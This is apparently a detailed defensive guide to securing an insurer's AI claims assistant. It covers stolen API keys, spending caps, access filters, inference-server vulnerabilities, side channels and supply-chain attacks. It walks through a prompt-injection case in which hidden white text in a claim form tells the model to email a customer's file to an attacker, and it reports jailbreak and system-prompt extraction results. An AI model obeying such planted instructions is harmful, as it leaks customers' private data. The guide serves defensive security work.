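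Researchers at Cybernews examined 38,630 Android apps that advertise AI features and found at least one hard-coded secret in 72% of them, according to TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data*. These old keys help to explain that figure. SC Media's *Android AI apps expose millions of files due to hardcoded secrets* adds that over 81% of the secrets belonged to Google Cloud, a group that includes database details, so the 72% is not the share of apps that leak a key to a model. Ibrahim and colleagues exploited hard-coded credentials in roughly 2% of their sample, which is closer to that share, though their method missed some.

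If the insurer's website shows a Google map of approved repair shops, someone should check today whether its key also works for Gemini.

### How thieves resell access

The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for gaining illegal access to a language model, most often with stolen cloud credentials. Sysdig's *LLMjacking* describes attackers who broke into a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They copied the cloud credentials on it and tried them on ten hosted model services. Stolen access is easy to sell because using a model is expensive and the thief, who pays nothing for it, can offer a discount.

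Thieves later began enabling models that the victim had never used, which raised the potential cost to over $100,000 a day, according to CyberInsider. That 2024 estimate is for heavy use of a model that was expensive at the time. In another case, Sysdig found that an attacker had started with test credentials from a public storage folder and moved through 19 identities in the victim's AWS account. The attacker used the account's models and also rented GPU machines to train a model. Narrower permissions on the first credentials would have made this much harder.

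The best-documented resale business is the one Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and two months later named four of them, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that members collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's amended complaint specifically mentions stolen Azure API keys. Some members wrote tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and buyers used them to make prohibited content such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

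A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. Suspected members then began to blame each other, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. One email described a proxy, which is a server that uses stolen keys to forward buyers' requests to the model. The proxy reportedly had over 3,500 users, but that number comes from an anonymous tip and may be wrong. If a company's key ends up in such a proxy, the company's account will appear to be producing illegal images, which may be worse for the company than the bill.

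Some thieves look for servers that need no key. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports an average of 972 a day and describes an organised chain in which criminals find exposed servers, check that they work and sell the access. The sessions show that attackers would soon find an exposed server, but because they all took place on decoys, they don't show how many real victims there were.

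Thieves can find many exposed servers. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, accepts requests only from its own computer by default, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that scans over 293 days found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries. Far fewer were reachable at any one time, since 36% appeared only once and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. SentinelLABS describes the persistent servers as "often lacking authentication" but doesn't give the percentage that lacked it. Over 48% of all the servers advertised that their models could request tools, so a stranger might be able to do more with them than generate text.

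This matters to the insurer because an engineer setting up its backup model during an outage will be tempted to open the server to every address and restrict access later. The server should accept connections only from the backend and still require a credential from it.

### Set rate and spending limits

The insurer can work out what a theft might cost. In September 2026 the list price of Claude Opus 5.5 was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A normal day for the claims assistant then costs:

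- Input: 100 million tokens × $4 per million = $400
- Output: 25 million tokens × $20 per million = $500
- Total: $900

For an insurer that normally spends $900 a day on model calls, a thief who multiplies the traffic by 20 raises the bill to $18,000 a day. If the theft starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and no one notices until 6 a.m. on Monday, the insurer owes $45,000. A daily cap of 1.5 times normal spending would limit each day's bill to $1,350.

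The provider has to enforce this cap, because a thief with the key can send requests straight to the model API, where the backend can't count them. The insurer should also test what happens at the limit, because a "budget" on some cloud platforms only sends an email and lets the spending continue. Billing records can lag behind use, so even a cap that blocks requests may let through somewhat more than $1,350.

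A spending cap limits the bill but can cause an outage. At $18,000 a day, the traffic costs $750 an hour, so the account reaches its $1,350 cap after 1 hour and 48 minutes. The provider then rejects every request, including those from customers. An alert on hourly spending gives staff a chance to revoke the key before that happens. Separate caps for separate credentials also help, because a thief who steals the testing key can then exhaust only the testing budget.

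Real customers can also reach the cap. If a storm doubles the number of claims, a day's use costs $1,800, and a strict cap would shut the assistant down when people need it most. Someone on call needs the authority to raise the cap and should raise it when the storm warning comes out.

A rate limit restricts how fast requests can arrive. The assistant averages about 35 requests a minute, so a limit of 150 leaves room for busy hours and blocks most of the thief's traffic, which would average nearly 700. A thief sending 150 requests a minute at the normal 1.8 cents each could still spend $3,888 in a day, so the insurer also needs the spending cap. The provider should also limit tokens per minute if it can, since a thief may send far longer requests than a customer would.

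The backend can add a much tighter limit for each customer. Thirty questions a day would be enough for almost anyone with a damaged kitchen. At the usual request size, a question that takes three requests costs 5.4 cents, so the insurer would spend at most $1.62 a day on each customer.

### Log calls and rotate keys

For each call, the backend should record the time, customer, credential, model, number of tokens and any tools the model requested. It can usually leave out the text of the call, which may include medical details and would make the log a target for theft.

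A call made with a valid stolen identity looks just like legitimate use at the API level, according to Red Sky Alliance, so comparing totals works better than examining single requests. If the backend sent 50,000 requests yesterday and the provider billed for a million, somebody else has the key. Thieves with wider cloud access leave other traces, such as new users, subscriptions to expensive models and new keys for Amazon's model service, according to Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims*.

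| Misuse | What the insurer's own logs show | What the provider's records and bill show |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen API key | Nothing unusual, since the requests bypass the backend | More requests than the backend sent, perhaps from unfamiliar addresses or at odd hours |
| A thief uses stolen cloud credentials | Nothing unusual in the backend's log | New users, keys and models in the cloud account's activity log; charges for models or GPU machines that nobody ordered |
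| Someone uses the assistant as a free general-purpose model | A few accounts with many requests, long answers or repeated use of the limit | About as many requests as the backend sent, but a higher bill |
| Strangers use the self-hosted backup model | Connections from outside addresses, busy chips and slow answers | No charge per token, so the bill may look normal |
| A customer reads another customer's file | A document whose owner is not the logged-in customer | Nothing unusual |

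Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one and revoking the old one. To avoid an interruption, the insurer can create the new key, switch the backend to it, and revoke the old key once its traffic falls to zero. Any requests that continue on the old key come from a forgotten program or a thief. Staff should find out which before they revoke the key, but if they suspect theft, they should revoke it at once ("Responding when a key, the code or the weights leak" gives the other steps).

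Deleting a key from the code doesn't revoke it. In a study of 10,331 Android and iPhone apps, David Schmidt, Sebastian Schrittwieser and Edgar Weippl found that developers often removed a secret from a later version but forgot to revoke it, so anyone with the old version could still use it (University of Vienna, *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025*).

### Check what each customer may read

Suppose a customer called Anna, whose claim number is 70412, asks the assistant for the decision letter on her neighbour's claim, 70413. She may be curious or have mistyped the number. Her login is valid, and the model outputs a request to the document-search tool with the number 70413.

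The assistant serves every customer, so the backend's credential for the document store gives access to every claim. If the backend runs the tool request without checking whose claim it is, the store returns the neighbour's letter. The backend adds the letter to its next request, and the model summarises it for Anna, perhaps including the neighbour's bank details. This can happen without a stolen key or an unusual bill.

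The backend can prevent this by adding Anna's customer number to every search. It must take that number from her login session, which neither she nor the model can change, and never from the model. The model may still choose the claim number, but a search for claim 70413 will find nothing because that claim's document doesn't belong to Anna.

An instruction in the system prompt, such as "only discuss the customer's own claims", is much weaker than a search filter. Ibrahim and colleagues got past topic restrictions in 28 of the 46 apps that had them, and extracted the hidden instructions from 34 of 58 apps whose servers added them. They tested older models, and newer ones may resist better. But a filter works however persuasive the customer is, because the model never receives the neighbour's letter.

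Searches without a claim number need the same filter. If Anna asks what the insurer usually pays for burst pipes on her street, a search by meaning across all claims could return passages from her neighbours' files. The backend must restrict the search to her documents before running it. Filtering the finished answer is not enough, because the model may have paraphrased a private detail in words the filter will not catch.

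The insurer has to apply the rule to every tool and every place that stores text. Before the backend reopens an earlier conversation, it should check that the conversation belongs to the logged-in customer. If it caches answers to save money, it must not reuse one customer's answer for another. Where the document store supports it, the backend should also pass proof of Anna's identity to the store and let the store check her permissions. If a programmer then forgets the filter in a new tool, the tool will return an error instead of leaking data.

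Before each release, staff can test all this with two invented customers. They log in as one and try to get the other's documents by claim number, by name and by description. They should inspect both the answers on the phone and the requests the backend sends to the model. If any of the other customer's documents appears in a request, the test has failed, even if the answer doesn't mention it.

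## Securing the inference server and separating its users

After a request passes the login, rate limits and key check, the inference server's software has to read it. The request may contain text from a stranger, a photo or a web address. The same program holds the weights in memory, along with the prompts of every user it is serving. If a flaw allows remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run their own program on the machine over the network, the attacker can copy the weights and prompts. Encrypted storage and confidential computing ("Encrypting the model while it runs") don't prevent this, because code inside the inference program can read whatever that program reads.

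The cloud company manages the server for the insurer's main model, but the insurer is responsible for its backup model's server. That server will probably run a popular open-source program such as vLLM, SGLang, LMDeploy, or Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM or Triton. Researchers have found serious flaws in all five. Each flaw below has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and most have a severity score out of 10, where 9 or more is critical.

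### How attackers get in through the software

A large model often needs several chips or machines, and the processes on them constantly exchange messages. Python's pickle format is convenient for this because it can convert almost any object into bytes and back. But pickled data contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python executes them when it loads the data. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, strongly discourages using pickle for this reason. If a process unpickles messages from the network, anyone who can send it a message can run code on the machine.

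Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the company found this mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, on a connection that required no password. Its researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to the next, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins "Adapted from vLLM". Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data, and Modular switched to a compact format called msgpack. The vLLM developers changed the default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. Nvidia added a check that the sender of each message knows a shared secret.

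How dangerous the flaw is depends on who can reach the connection. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry in a database that republishes maintainers' advisories, the vLLM flaw was in machines that connect to a primary one, so an attacker who had taken over the primary machine could use the flaw to take over the rest. Oligo found thousands of connections of this type open to the internet, but many kinds of software use the same messaging library, and Oligo claims only that some clearly belonged to inference servers.

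SGLang's fixes were incomplete when Oligo published its account in November 2025. On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC disclosed six more flaws in the program. No patch was available, and CERT/CC had been unable to coordinate with the maintainers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, describes the flaw that matters most for weights, which lets an outsider copy all of them from a server that has no API keys configured. SGLang's processes also still used pickle by default to exchange data. The maintainers had begun to replace it with msgpack, but CERT/CC said in August that the work was unfinished. Until it is finished, the insurer would do better to use another program.

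Other flaws are in the part of the server that reads users' requests, so the operator can't just block access to it. vLLM can accept a prompt as embeddings, the arrays of numbers into which a model converts text. An application can send an array in "sparse" form, which lists only the non-zero values and their positions. If a listed position lies outside the array, expanding the list overwrites memory that belongs to something else. PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses to load these arrays, stopped checking the positions by default in version 2.8.0, and vLLM didn't switch the check back on. According to OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), anyone with access to the API could use this flaw (CVE-2025-62164) to crash the server and possibly run code on it.

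The repair took several attempts. The first only switched the feature off by default and left the cause in place, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). A later check could fail when several such prompts arrived at once. Version 0.26.0 fixes this, according to NixOS's *vLLM*, an entry in a Linux project's security tracker. The insurer sends ordinary text, so it can leave the feature off and not depend on the later repairs.

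Pictures and video are risky because the server needs a decoder to read them, and decoders are complicated programs with a long history of memory errors. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), which covers CVE-2026-22778, describes a video decoder used by vLLM that could write a large layer of a picture into the space reserved for a smaller one. Operating systems normally make such errors hard to exploit by placing programs at random positions in memory, but vLLM responded to invalid images with an error message containing a memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, from the US government's vulnerability database, estimates that the leaked address cut an attacker's possible guesses from 4 billion to about eight. Only servers running a video model are vulnerable to the full attack. Requiring an API key did not prevent it, because one route processed the video before checking the key.

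The claims assistant needs photos but not video, so the insurer should choose a backup model that doesn't accept video. The backend can also decode each photo in a small isolated process and send the inference server a fresh copy. A malicious file would then attack a process that has no weights and no other customer's prompt in memory.

Many model APIs also let an application send a picture's web address instead of the picture. LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, downloaded such pictures without checking whether the address was inside the operator's network, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026). An outsider could therefore use the server to reach internal machines, an attack called server-side request forgery. The most valuable target is the cloud platform's metadata service, an internal address from which a machine gets its short-lived credentials.

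Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first such attack on the company's decoy server, which ran a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy, came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. In eight minutes the attacker tried the metadata service and looked for databases and administration pages. Nobody had published exploit code, but the advisory named the faulty file and the missing check, which Sysdig believes was enough. This was a single attack on one decoy, and the advisory had been on LMDeploy's own project page for three and a half days before it reached GitHub's main page, so an operator who followed the project page had more time to patch.

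LMDeploy's developers added an address check in version 0.12.3, but it covered only the first address, so a harmless-looking site could still redirect the server to an internal address. OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* lists versions up to 0.14.0 as vulnerable to this redirect. The insurer can avoid the problem by having its backend send the picture itself and reject any request that contains an address.

An operator can also install malicious code by downloading a model. Older weight files often use the pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only arrays of numbers with their names and descriptions. But a model download includes other files, and some contain code, such as the chat template, a short program that formats conversations like those in the model's training data. SGLang's function for sorting documents by relevance ran templates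 without restrictions, so a template could execute any Python code on the server. CERT/CC lists this as CVE-2026-5760. The attack works only if the operator loads the malicious model and somebody then uses the sorting function.

It is unclear when SGLang's developers fixed this. *CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-generated page from the security company Wiz, lists 0.5.11 as the first safe version, but Snyk, another security company, still listed no fixed version in May 2026. An operator should check SGLang's code for the restricted template environment that CERT/CC recommends.

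vLLM had a flaw with the same effect, CVE-2026-41523, because of a detail of Python. One security check on models used the "assert" statement, which is meant for debugging, and Python skips those statements in its optimised mode. On a server in that mode, a malicious model from Hugging Face could run code. The mode is off by default, and NVD lists 0.22.0 as the fixed version.

Several flaws that are not critical individually can also combine to let an attacker take over a server. In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described a chain of such flaws that began with an error message. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* explains that a very large request made the server return the name of a block of memory shared by its own processes. An outsider could use that name to reach the block, then use two further flaws to read and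 write beyond its limits. The attacker could then control the server, steal its models and change its answers. The flaws' individual severity scores were 8.1 and 7.5 in The Hacker News (2025) and 5.9 in BeyondMachines, so an operator who patched only critical flaws would have left the whole chain open.

Before version 0.26.0, vLLM's error messages for malformed requests could include the server's username and file paths, according to NixOS. The backend should keep error messages in its own log and show the customer a generic one.

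| Flaw | Affected versions | What the attack requires | Severity | First fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, embeddings (CVE-2025-62164) | 0.10.2 to 0.11.0 | Access to the API | 8.8 | 0.11.1, which switches the feature off by default | OSV |
| vLLM, video (CVE-2026-22778) | 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 | A server with a video model | 9.8 | 0.14.1 | OSV |
| LMDeploy, web addresses (CVE-2026-33626) | 0.12.2 and earlier | A server with a model that accepts pictures | 7.5 | 0.12.3 | OSV, Sysdig |
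| SGLang, chat template (CVE-2026-5760) | Before 0.5.11 (disputed) | An operator who loads a malicious model | 9.8 | 0.5.11 (disputed) | Wiz |
| SGLang, copying of weights (CVE-2026-15978) | 0.5.15 and earlier | Network access to a server without API keys | 7.5 | None by 30 July 2026 | INCIBE, CERT/CC |
| Triton, chain of three | Before 25.07 | Network access | 8.1, 7.5 and 5.9 | 25.07 | TechRepublic, BeyondMachines |

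The scores don't reflect what the data is worth. A score of 7.5 seems low for a flaw that lets an attacker steal every weight, which would be a disaster for the developer of a secret model. The insurer's backup model is open-weight, so the insurer would lose nothing if the weights were stolen and should worry more about its customers' prompts.

### Keeping customers apart on a shared system

A hosting company usually runs each customer's work in a container, which gives a program its own files and view of the machine. Containers on one machine still share the core of the operating system, and often a network, a store of software images and a cloud identity. A flaw in any of these can let one customer reach another's data. The risk is greatest where customers can upload their own models, because a model file can contain untrusted code that the host then runs.

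Wiz tested three such companies in research published in 2024. The researchers uploaded a pickle model to Hugging Face, and it ran their code when they sent it a request. They then used the metadata service to obtain the machine's credentials and gain wider access to the cluster, the group of machines on which the containers ran. They also found that an app on Hugging Face's Spaces service could write to a registry of software images shared with other customers, so an attacker might have been able to replace another customer's software.

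At Replicate, the researchers' container shared a network with another program that had an open connection to a request queue. The researchers could insert commands into that connection. The queue served several customers, so an attacker could have read their prompts and altered the models' answers.

In its *SAPwned* research, Wiz submitted what looked like an ordinary training job to SAP AI Core, got round the network rules and reached internal services that required no password. The researchers gained administrator rights over the cluster and access to customers' cloud credentials. Wiz reported the problems privately and all three companies addressed them before it published, so the cases don't describe those services today. They still show why a host should treat every uploaded model as hostile and separate customers with a stronger barrier than a container, such as a virtual machine for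 each customer.

Permissions can also be too broad within one company's account. *ModeLeak* (2024), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes two flaws that Google has since fixed in Vertex AI, its platform for training and hosting models. Someone with permission to run a custom training job could gain the much wider permissions of the platform's own service identity and read data across the project. A malicious model that an employee deployed from a public source could copy the project's other fine-tuned models, including adapters, the small files of extra weights that fine-tuning often produces.

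If the insurer fine-tunes a model on old claim letters, the model could reproduce details from them, so the insurer should keep it in a separate project from its experiments and let only a few people deploy models there. It should also ask its cloud provider whether other customers' uploaded code ever runs on the machines that answer its requests.

### What response times reveal

Tenants can learn something about each other from a shared cache, even without a flaw that gives access to memory. The inference server computes intermediate results for every token in a prompt. If the next prompt begins with the same tokens, the server can reuse the cached results and start its answer sooner. This saves the claims assistant money because all its requests begin with the same system prompt.

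The faster start also shows that somebody recently sent a prompt with that beginning. If an attacker sends "My claim for the fire at 14 Mill Lane" and the answer starts unusually quickly, they can infer that another prompt began the same way. The attacker has to guess the words, so the method works better for confirming a suspicion than for reading an unknown conversation.

In tests for CVE-2025-46570, researchers could tell almost perfectly whether vLLM had the beginning of a prompt in its cache once the match was eight tokens long. OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025) gives an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two cases. The maintainers rated the flaw as low severity. Small timing differences are harder to measure on a busy network than in a laboratory.

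Commercial services had the same problem. Gu, Li and colleagues (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025) timed responses from 17 API providers and detected caches shared between users at seven of them, including OpenAI. After the researchers reported this, several providers stopped sharing caches between organisations or documented how their caches worked. vLLM's developers added a "salt", a value that the application can attach to a request so that only requests with the same salt share cached results.

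The insurer's customers all use its account, so giving each organisation a separate cache still leaves those customers sharing one. A different salt for each customer would separate them, but the server would then have to process the system prompt again for each customer. The insurer can keep most of the benefit of caching by inserting a random string, different for each customer, immediately after the system prompt. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, so customers share the cached system prompt and nothing after it.

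### What packet sizes reveal

Chat products usually stream an answer, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the time between packets. An internet provider, or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, can record both.

In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University used packet sizes to work out the length of each token, then trained a language model to guess the text. They report accurately reconstructing 29% of an assistant's responses and identifying the topic of 55%. Providers responded by padding the packets or sending several tokens together.

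In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried to infer only a conversation's topic from its encrypted traffic, and found that this could work even when tokens were sent in groups. They recorded traffic from 28 models answering questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed with unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings. Many of the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of target conversations found. In a harder simulation, with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, for many models every alarm was correct, but the classifiers found only 5% to 20% of the target conversations. That could be enough for an observer who wanted to identify only a few of the people asking about a topic.

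OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral added random text of varying length to each streamed piece, so that the size of the piece reveals less. McDonald and Bar Or tested padding, grouping tokens and inserting false packets, and found that each reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

The provider's padding covers only the connection between the provider and the insurer's backend. A person in the café can watch the separate connection between the customer's phone and the backend. The simplest remedy is for the backend to wait for the full answer, pad it to one of a few fixed sizes and send it all at once. The customer then waits a few seconds longer, and an observer can still tell that the customer is talking to an insurer, but will find it much harder to tell a question about a broken window from one about a cancer diagnosis.

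### Hardening the backup server

The insurer should take these steps in order, because the first few protect it even against undiscovered flaws. Each step comes with a test that staff can run before the server handles real claims and after every change.

1. **Open no public port.** The inference server should accept connections only from the backend, and its internal processes only from each other. An API key is a useful second barrier but can't replace a closed port. For a long series of vLLM versions, from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, an attacker could bypass the key check, a flaw that NixOS scores at 9.1. The default settings may also be unsafe: OSV's *PYSEC-2026-536* (2026) describes an SGLang process that accepted pickle messages on every network interface. To test this step, staff should scan all the server's ports from a home internet connection and then from an unrelated machine in the office.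 Both scans should find nothing. Reading the configuration isn't enough, because vLLM needed a fix before one of its internal connections stayed on the private interface that the operator had set (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026)).

2. **Accept only safe file formats.** Weights should be in safetensors, and the server should refuse pickle files and any option to run Python code from a model's download page. Someone should also read the chat template, which is usually short enough to check by hand. For the test, a developer can make a harmless pickle file that writes a line to a log when it loads. The server should reject the file, and the line should never appear in the log.

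3. **Pin and verify the model.** The insurer should download one exact version, record a cryptographic hash of every file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and keep the files in its own storage. The server should compare the hashes each time it starts and never fetch a newer version by itself. This prevents a later change to the public page from reaching the server, though it can't show that the original was honest. Staff can test it by changing one byte in a copy of the weights, after which the server should refuse to start.

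4. **Give the server the least permission it needs.** The program should run without administrator rights, under a cloud identity that can read one model folder and write logs. On AWS the insurer should require the stricter version of the metadata service, IMDSv2, which issues credentials only after a type of request that a simple download function can't make. Sysdig considers this the best value of any single control against attacks like the one on LMDeploy. As a test, an engineer should open a command line inside the container and try to read the claim documents, list other storage and obtain the machine's credentials. Every attempt should fail.

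5. **Block outbound traffic.** An inference server answers requests and has little reason to start connections of its own. It needs the model store and the logging service, and a firewall can block everything else, so that an attacker who gets in can't easily download tools or send data out. (For secret weights, a limit on the volume of outbound data helps too, as "Preventing theft of the weight files" explains.) A firewall around the machine doesn't stop a program from connecting to databases on the same machine, so these need passwords or should run elsewhere. The test is to request an outside website from the server, both by name and by numerical address, and to confirm that the request fails and sets off an alert.

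6. **Patch within hours.** The insurer should keep a list of every inference program and library it runs, and someone on call should receive alerts from each project's own page as well as from the large databases. A monthly update is far too slow when an attack can follow an advisory overnight. Staff can run a drill with an invented advisory: start a clock, install a new version on a spare server, run the usual test claims, switch the traffic over and note the time. If that takes more than about 12 hours, they need a quicker procedure. They should also practise for a flaw with no patch, as happened with SGLang in July, by switching off the affected feature or taking the backup server out of service while the main model continues to answer claims.

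## Securing the connections to tools, gateways and suppliers

Even with a secure inference server, the insurer's backend acts on text that a model generates and relies on programs and companies that the insurer doesn't run. The claims assistant has six connections of this kind. An attacker who controls one can read, and usually change, the data that crosses it.

| Connection | What crosses it | What an attacker who controls it gains |
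|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Every prompt and answer, and the credentials for both models | Customers' conversations, free use of the models, and the ability to alter answers and tool requests |
| Document store | Searches from the backend; claim forms, letters and medical reports in return | Every file in the store, or, with one hostile document, a way to put text in front of the model |
| Email tool | Addresses, messages and attachments | Emails in the insurer's name with real claim details in them |
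| Software packages | Code that the insurer's machines download and run | Whatever the program that loads the package can reach, often including its credentials |
| Analytics supplier | Records of what customers open and click, with their names if the insurer sends them | A list of customers to deceive, and perhaps what they type if the supplier's script runs on the page |
| Support supplier | Complaints, screenshots and sometimes staff logins | Private details, and any system that those logins open |

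Most of these attacks require a break-in somewhere. The exception is the hostile document, because the insurer invites the public to submit documents.

### Instructions hidden in a claim form

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a model will process. It works because the system prompt, the customer's question and the contents of a claim form all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with markers between them. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority and to treat documents as information rather than instructions, but this is only a learned tendency. Nothing in the inference server stops a sentence in a document from influencing the output as an instruction would.

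Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers largely fixed it by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so the database never executes the data. But a language model has no separate input for data.

Suppose Anna, the customer with claim 70412, hires a repair firm after a pipe bursts, and the firm fills in the claim form for her. A dishonest employee at the firm adds a line in white text on the white page, telling the assistant to email the complete claim file to a certain address before answering any question about the claim. A week later, Anna asks the assistant whether the insurer has approved her claim.

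1. The model requests a document search, and the backend fetches the form. The search filter allows this because the form belongs to Anna's claim.
2. The backend extracts the text of the form, including the white letters, and sends it to the model.
3. The model outputs a request for the email tool, with the employee's address as the recipient and the claim file as the attachment.
4. A careless backend sends the file, which includes Anna's bank details and a list of her valuables. The model then answers her question in the normal way, and she notices nothing.

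The login and the per-customer filter (see "Controlling who can call the model") worked correctly here. The request came from Anna's own session and concerned her own file, so the attacker was in effect using her permissions.

The best check is to prevent the model from choosing the recipient. The email tool should have no argument for an address. The backend looks up the address on file for the logged-in customer and uses that, so the model has no way to supply the employee's address. A weaker version lets the model supply an address and rejects it if it differs from the one on file. That also works in this case, but a programmer could get the comparison wrong.

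Attachments need a similar limit. If the tool can send only a decision letter or a payment receipt, a request to send the complete file fails even when the recipient is correct.

The third check is confirmation. Before the backend sends anything, the app shows Anna the document's name and the address, and waits for her to tap a button. The app must take both values from the request the backend is about to carry out. If the model wrote the confirmation message, the hidden instruction could make the model describe a different email.

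An attacker might try to bypass the first check with two requests, one to change Anna's email address and another to send the letter. The assistant therefore shouldn't have a tool for changing contact details. Customers can change them on an ordinary form after re-entering their password.

Data can also leave without the email tool. If the app displays pictures from the web, an instruction can make the model include a picture whose address contains Anna's bank details. When her phone tries to load the picture, it will send those details to the attacker's server. The app should show plain text and load nothing from addresses in the model's output.

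These checks limit what the assistant does but not what it writes. A hidden line could still make it tell Anna that the insurer has rejected her claim and that she should call a number to appeal. To reduce this risk, the insurer's app can show the claim's status and the insurer's phone number next to the answer, taken directly from the insurer's records.

### How much the model's own defences help

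Developers also train models to ignore instructions in documents, and some add classifiers to detect them. A defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks may still do little against an attacker who can keep rewording them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

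Anthropic reported a much better result in November 2025. In its tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser assistant, an attacker that adapted its attempts succeeded about 1% of the time, which the company still called a meaningful risk. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first concerns defences from research papers, while Anthropic tested its own commercial model with several protections. Both also predate the models the insurer would use today.

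Even a 1% success rate is too high for a tool that can send out claim files. If each hostile form had an independent 1% chance of working, someone who submitted 100 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The insurer should prefer a model that resists injection well, because fewer attacks will reach the backend's checks, but it shouldn't give the model a dangerous tool just because the model scored well on a test.

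### Why a gateway concentrates risk

A gateway suits the insurer because its main and backup models come from different developers. The backend sends every request to the gateway, and staff can switch models by changing one setting. But the gateway needs a credential for each model, and every prompt passes through its memory in readable form. If several departments share the gateway, one break-in exposes all of those departments. The attacker could also add a request to send an email to a model's answer before it reaches the backend, which couldn't tell that the model hadn't produced the request.

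On 24 March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway that developers also use as a library for calling different companies' models. They uploaded two malicious releases to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Version 1.82.7 had the code in the gateway's main server file. Version 1.82.8 added a start-up file. Python runs this file automatically, according to FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack. A machine with that version installed could therefore run the malware even if none of its programs used LiteLLM.

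The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys for other machines, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. It also collected environment variables, the settings an operating system passes to a program, which often include API keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the company.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that had already been compromised. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains that the company's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. The scan shared an environment with the steps that publish new releases, and permanent publishing passwords were available there as environment variables. The attackers appear to have taken a password and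 uploaded their releases straight to PyPI. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a customer who reviewed all of it would have found nothing wrong.

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the bad releases were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI runs the registry and received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If LiteLLM's figure were right, the releases would have been quarantined before anyone reported them. A company checking whether it installed one should cover the whole period that LiteLLM lists as risky, from 10:39 to 16:00.

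The download counts differ too. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives over 40,000, and PyPI gives over 119,000. Neither figure is the number of victims, because one company's build machines can download a package hundreds of times a day. PyPI's count also shows how common it is to accept whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or some 258,000 in that time, so roughly 46% of installations fetched a malicious release.

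The bad releases did not affect users of LiteLLM's own cloud service or its official Docker image (a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs). The image fixes the version of each dependency, or outside package that a program uses. Some people who had never chosen LiteLLM were at risk because other AI tools install it as a dependency. Datadog Security Labs advises companies to assume that all credentials on any machine that installed a bad release are compromised.

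### A poisoned package inside AI clients

A week later the same kind of attack reached software on users' own computers. Axios is a JavaScript package that programs use to send web requests. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of it, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, on npm. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) explains in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* that the attacker had added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, whose name imitates that of a well-known package. The dependency's code ran during installation and gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* lists Windows, macOS and Linux as affected.

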